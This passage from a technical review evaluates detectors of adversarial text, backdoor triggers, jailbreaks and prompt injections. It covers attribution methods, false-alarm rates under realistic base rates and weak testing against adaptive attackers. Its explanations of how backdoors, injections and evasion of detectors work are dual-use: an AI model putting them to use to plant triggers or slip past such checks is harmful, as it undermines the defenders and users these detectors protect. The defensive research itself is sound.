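| Attention rollout | 79.6% |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 79.8% |
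| Integrated Gradients, 25 steps | 81.2% |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 81.1% |
| Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 82.3% |
| Grad-SAM | 84.3% |
| Plain gradient | 88.7% |

Integrated Gradients with 100 steps performed more like random masking than like the plain gradient. It caught 92% of adversarial texts but flagged about 27% of clean ones. It also ranked the edited words lower, with an NDCG of 0.64 to 0.65, compared with more than 0.7 for the plain gradient. Tuck and Verma write that 50 to 100 steps can improve detection, but that is true only compared with using fewer steps.

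This is the most direct comparison of the two attributions in any of these detectors, and it agrees with the planted-token tests on BERT. But it covers only one setting, and Tuck and Verma do not state the baseline or how they reduced each vector to one number, either of which could change the ranking considerably. The other masking detectors do not use Integrated Gradients, and GPS's comparison with TextShield cannot isolate its effect because TextShield combines four attributions.

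### Access, cost and accuracy

For a 200-word text, the masking detectors and two attribution-based detectors have the following requirements. The figures for the Explainability-Guided Vote (EGV) again assume 50 steps and nine variants.

| Detector | Access needed | Forward / backward passes | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | Logits | 201 / 0 | 3,000 |
| SHAP detector | Network internals | Depends on the reference texts | About 750 to 80,000 |
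| TextDefense | Probabilities | 201 / 0, or 11 / 0 with ten sampled words | About 200, for the threshold |
| GPS | Gradients and last layer | 21 / 1 | 5,000 |
| EGV | Gradients | 60 / 50 | None |
| TextShield | Gradients | Unclear | 4,000 per category |

GPS can need even less computation, since with only five masked words it kept more than 98% of the performance it had with 50. TextDefense with sampled words is the least demanding option for a defender who sees only probabilities. WDR needs a lot of computation on long texts, although its largest scores contained most of the signal.

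The published scores can't be used to rank these detectors because the victim models, edited texts and measures all differ. Against TextFooler on IMDB, WDR has an F1 of 94.2% with DistilBERT and TextShield has an F1 of 96.6% with BERT, while GPS has an accuracy of 91.9% with RoBERTa. Such differences can have a large effect. On the same dataset and attack, the reconstructed TextShield had an accuracy of 87.0% with RoBERTa and 75.6% with DeBERTa.

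Some detectors have been compared in the same setup. WDR and TextDefense were each compared with FGWS on the same texts, and GPS with TextShield and the sharpness detector. But Huber and colleagues took FGWS's results from its original paper, so their 19-point lead over it on IMDB is less certain.

Tuck and Verma did not run WDR or TextDefense. They chose TextShield and the sharpness detector for comparison partly because these had already outperformed older methods, including WDR. However, TextShield's advantage over WDR is based on figures copied from an earlier paper. It is therefore still unclear whether GPS detects more attacks than WDR, which needs no gradients.

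## What the detection results mean for use in practice

Researchers usually test detectors of adversarial text on equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts. Shen and colleagues tested TextShield this way, and Tuck and Verma did the same with GPS. Both teams kept only the attacks that had changed the classifier's label. A company that filters reviews would instead receive mostly clean texts and an unknown number of failed attacks.

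### When most texts are clean

Suppose one text in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of adversarial texts and flags 10% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 texts, it flags 90 of the 100 adversarial ones and 9,990 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 0.9% of the 10,080 texts it flags are adversarial. On a test set with equal numbers of adversarial and clean texts, 90% of the texts it flags would be adversarial.

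If $\pi$ is the share of adversarial texts, $R$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\pi}{R\pi + f(1 - \pi)}$$

Half of the alarms are correct when the false positive rate is $f = R\pi/(1 - \pi)$, where $R$ is recall and $\pi$ is the fraction of inputs that are adversarial. With the numbers above, $f$ is 0.9 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.09%. The table keeps recall at 90%.

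| Share of adversarial texts | Correct alarms, 10% false positives | Correct alarms, 1% false positives | False positive rate at which half the alarms are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 91% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% | 48% | 0.91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 0.09% |

TextShield flagged roughly 3 to 11% of clean texts in its tests against word substitutions, and Alert-ME flagged 13% on average. If one text in 1,000 were an attack, even a 3% rate would produce about 30 false alarms for every attack. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more attacks.

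Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit systems that look for intruders in computer networks. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, and rarely 1 in 1,000.

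The usual test sets are also too small to measure such low rates. If half of Tuck and Verma's 1,000 test texts are clean, a single false alarm means a rate of 0.2%. A detector would have to process about 3,300 clean texts without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its false-alarm rate is below 0.09%.

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the defender does next. Reading 10,080 texts to find 90 attacks is rarely worthwhile. TextShield instead replaces suspect words and classifies the text again, which often leaves a clean text's label unchanged. If this defence lowers accuracy on clean texts by $c$ points and raises it on adversarial texts by $b$ points, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of adversarial texts exceeds $c/(b + c)$. Shen and colleagues' figures for BERT and TextFooler give these break-even points:

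| Dataset | Loss on clean texts | Gain on adversarial texts | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.6 points | 44.0 points | 1.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 1.7 points | 54.5 points | 3.0% |
| IMDB | 4.0 points | 58.5 points | 6.4% |

If one text in 1,000 were adversarial, the defence would cause more errors than it prevents on all three datasets. It could still be worth using if the errors attackers cause do much more harm than ordinary ones, as they might in a fraud filter. Adversarial texts could also be far more common for a classifier that people have a financial reason to attack.

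### Failed attacks

Attacks such as TextFooler run the classifier on many edited versions of a text before one changes the label. If the attacker does this on the defender's own system, the detector receives many failed attempts for each success. Tests that leave out the failed attempts don't measure how well the detector catches them. Alert-ME, for instance, seemed to catch most of the edited texts that fooled RoBERTa but only about a fifth of those that did not.

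Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, measured this effect for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document or web page for a language model to read. They ran five detectors, none of which uses gradient attributions, on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts per model, and scored successful and failed attacks separately. The table shows the AUC for two of the detectors, Attention Tracker and PIShield. Attention Tracker measures whether the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction. PIShield is a linear classifier trained to recognise injected prompts from the model's internal state.

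| Model and detector | All attacks | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3.6, PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Gemma 4, Attention Tracker | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Gemma 4, PIShield | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

On Qwen, the two detectors look equally good across all attacks, but Attention Tracker would be far ahead in a test with only successful attacks. On Gemma, testing only successful attacks would reverse the ranking. A published comparison of text detectors could change just as much if it included failed attacks.

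### Edits that change the right label

Some adversarial edits change the meaning of a text so much that the classifier's new label is correct. A benchmark counts an alarm on such a text as a success, although the classifier made no mistake. If a defence restores the old label, it creates an error that the benchmark also counts as a success.

Shen and colleagues themselves checked a sample of 200 adversarial sentences. The original label still applied to 96.4% of the texts from the genetic attack, 95.0% from PWWS, 94.3% from the improved genetic attack and 93.0% from TextFooler. With a sample of this size, the differences between the attacks could easily be due to chance.

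The TextShield paper also repeats the test of the full defence on sentences that people had checked. For BERT, ten of the twelve scores on adversarial texts moved by less than a point, and the largest drop was 2.9 points. The comparison is approximate because the paper calls the scores accuracy in the first test and F1 in the second. Still, label changes probably explain little of TextShield's result.

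They could matter more elsewhere, since Garg and Ramakrishnan's outside annotators identified the right sentiment clearly less often in texts edited by TextFooler than in the originals. People who check their own test data may also be more lenient than readers who haven't seen the original text.

### Attackers who know about the detector

A detector that works against attackers who are unaware of it may fail against one who adapts to it. Its scores on standard attacks therefore do not guarantee any minimum level of performance against an adaptive attacker.

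Only some of the papers test this. Mozes and colleagues ran preliminary tests for FGWS, and the TextDefense and Alert-ME papers report fuller ones. TextDefense did well in one test but poorly in another, and the attackers in Alert-ME's test were probably too weak to show much. Shen and colleagues report no such test for TextShield, and Tuck and Verma's main experiments do not include one for GPS.

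Experience with prompt injections suggests that the omission matters. One earlier detector gives a language model a secret key to repeat while it reads a suspect text, and raises an alarm if the key is missing from the reply. According to *DataSentinel* (2025), this method wrongly flags many clean texts and misses many attacks, particularly strong ones that adapt to it. Detectors based on attributions have a further weakness, because small edits can change a text's attributions without changing its label.

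### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a classifier during training, such as "label every text containing the word 'cf' as negative". Here, "cf" is the trigger. In *Unmasking Backdoors*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) look for triggers using attention and the plain gradient, without a path integral.

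Let $a_k$ be the attention that token $k$ receives, averaged over all layers and heads, and $g_k$ the length of the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to its embedding. With $\bar a$ and $\bar g$ as the averages over the text, the score of the text is

$$\psi(x) = \max_k \; (a_k - \bar a)\,\frac{g_k}{\bar g}$$

Dividing by $\bar g$ removes the effect of the gradients' overall size, so the score depends on whether one token stands out from the others. TextShield, by contrast, can also react to large gradients throughout a text. If the score exceeds a threshold, the defence changes one or two characters in the most suspicious token and classifies the text again.

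Das and colleagues tested three attacks on SST-2, IMDB and AG News. In all nine settings with BERT, the share of texts with a trigger assigned to the attacker's class fell to 0.0% with the defence. This is surprisingly low, because the defended classifier still mislabelled about 8% of clean SST-2 texts, and some of its mistakes should fall in that class. The calculation may exclude such mistakes.

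Other classifiers were harder to protect. On SST-2, one attack on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, still succeeded on 20.1% of texts. Accuracy on unaltered texts was 81.5%, compared with 92.4% for two rival defences. On AG News, an attack on DeBERTa succeeded on 48.5% of texts, compared with 3.9% under ONION, a rival method that deletes words to which a language model assigns low probability.

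The threshold is the 95th percentile of scores on clean texts, so about 5% of clean texts trigger a false alarm. For ALBERT, the threshold is the 65th percentile, so about 35% do. Most of these false alarms do little harm because changing one unimportant word rarely changes a label, but an operator could not use the alarms to identify attackers.

These results fit the tests by Bastings and colleagues, where ranking tokens by the length of the plain gradient put nearly all planted tokens at the top on BERT. A trigger is a planted token that an attacker chose. Synonym attacks are harder to spot because they usually spread their effect over several ordinary words. Das and colleagues also tried three phrases as triggers, and the attacks succeeded on only 1.2 to 5.8% of texts because the classifier relied mostly on one token in each phrase. They did not test an attacker who knows about the defence,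 or triggers that consist of a writing style or sentence structure, where no single token needs to stand out.

### Harmful and injected prompts

Several detectors for language models also use gradients, but the two described here do not use a path integral. *GradSafe* (2024) pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to some of its parameters. It flags the prompt if this gradient points in a similar direction to those of known harmful prompts. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) ignores the signs of the gradients and compares them with those of both safe and unsafe examples. Because both methods take gradients with respect to the model's parameters, neither scores individual words.

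Yang and colleagues' method had a precision of 0.889 and a recall of 0.925 on XSTest, a constructed set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. On ToxicChat, which comes from real user conversations, its precision was 0.714 and its recall 0.779. The XSTest results imply that it flagged about 9% of the safe prompts. If it had the same error rates where one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe, only about 1% of the prompts it flagged would be unsafe. Ordinary safe prompts may be easier to classify than those in XSTest, many of which resemble unsafe requests.

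Other methods take plain gradients with respect to the input, as the text detectors do. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) describes two defences against jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. One flags a prompt if a loss based on the model's refusals has a large gradient at the prompt's embeddings, because a successful jailbreak, like adversarial text, often stops working when its embeddings change slightly. The other ranks tokens by how strongly they push the model towards an agreeable reply. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) adapts this ranking to find false answers that an attacker has planted in documents.

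*Localize and Neutralize* (2026) uses gradient lengths to locate instructions hidden in images, and proves that the method can give misleading results depending on which output is chosen. If the attacker's desired answer starts with a word that the model would have produced anyway, the gradient for that word contains almost no information about the attack.

*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) detects injected instructions in text by combining plain parameter gradients with the model's hidden states, the vectors inside its layers. Trained on 100 clean and 100 injected texts, the detector reached 99.6% accuracy on similar texts and 96.9% when both the documents and the instructions came from new sources. Hidden states alone reached 99.3% and 96.2%, so the gradients added less than a percentage point. The clean texts were encyclopedia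 and news articles. Recipes and software manuals would be a harder test, because they normally contain instructions and the detector looks for instructions of any kind.

Attributions can also mislead a defence even when they correctly identify what influenced the model. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a banking service. They used a gradient-free form of leave-one-out to compare how much the user's request and outside text supported an action. In 24 matched cases, they moved one necessary detail, such as the payee's account number, from the request to a legitimate tool's answer. The user had still authorised the same action, but it looked more like an attack in every case.

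*AttriGuard* (2026) checks, without using gradients, whether an action comes from the user's request or from outside text. In one test, it blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, a high word score may show that the word influenced a classifier's label, but it doesn't show whether an attacker or an honest writer chose the word.

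Singh and Chaudhary and *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* do apply Integrated Gradients to prompts, but not to flag attacks.

### What a sound evaluation would contain

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common pitfalls in each. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review that still recommends their list, names neglect of the base rate, testing only in the lab and unsuitable assumptions about the attacker among the ten. For a detector of adversarial text, a sound evaluation would contain:

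1. Clean texts from the place where the detector will run, with their typos, slang and unusual topics. At a false positive rate of 0.09%, 100,000 clean texts would produce about 90 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.
2. A threshold chosen on separate data before the final test. The results should include recall at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, and precision for several plausible shares of adversarial texts.
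3. Separate results for successful attacks, failed attacks and edits that changed the right label. The readers who judge the labels should not know which texts an attacker has edited.
4. Attacks and sources of text that are missing from the training data, since a detector trained on misspellings can do poorly on word substitutions.
5. Simple rival methods on the same texts, such as the classifier's confidence, word frequency and text length. Gupta and Tembey cite a case in which length and position could explain a detector's high score. To justify Integrated Gradients, the same detector should also run with plain gradients and with randomly chosen words.
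6. Attackers who know how the detector works and have as much access as a real attacker could get. They should do at least as well as attackers who ignore the detector, since otherwise the test is too weak.
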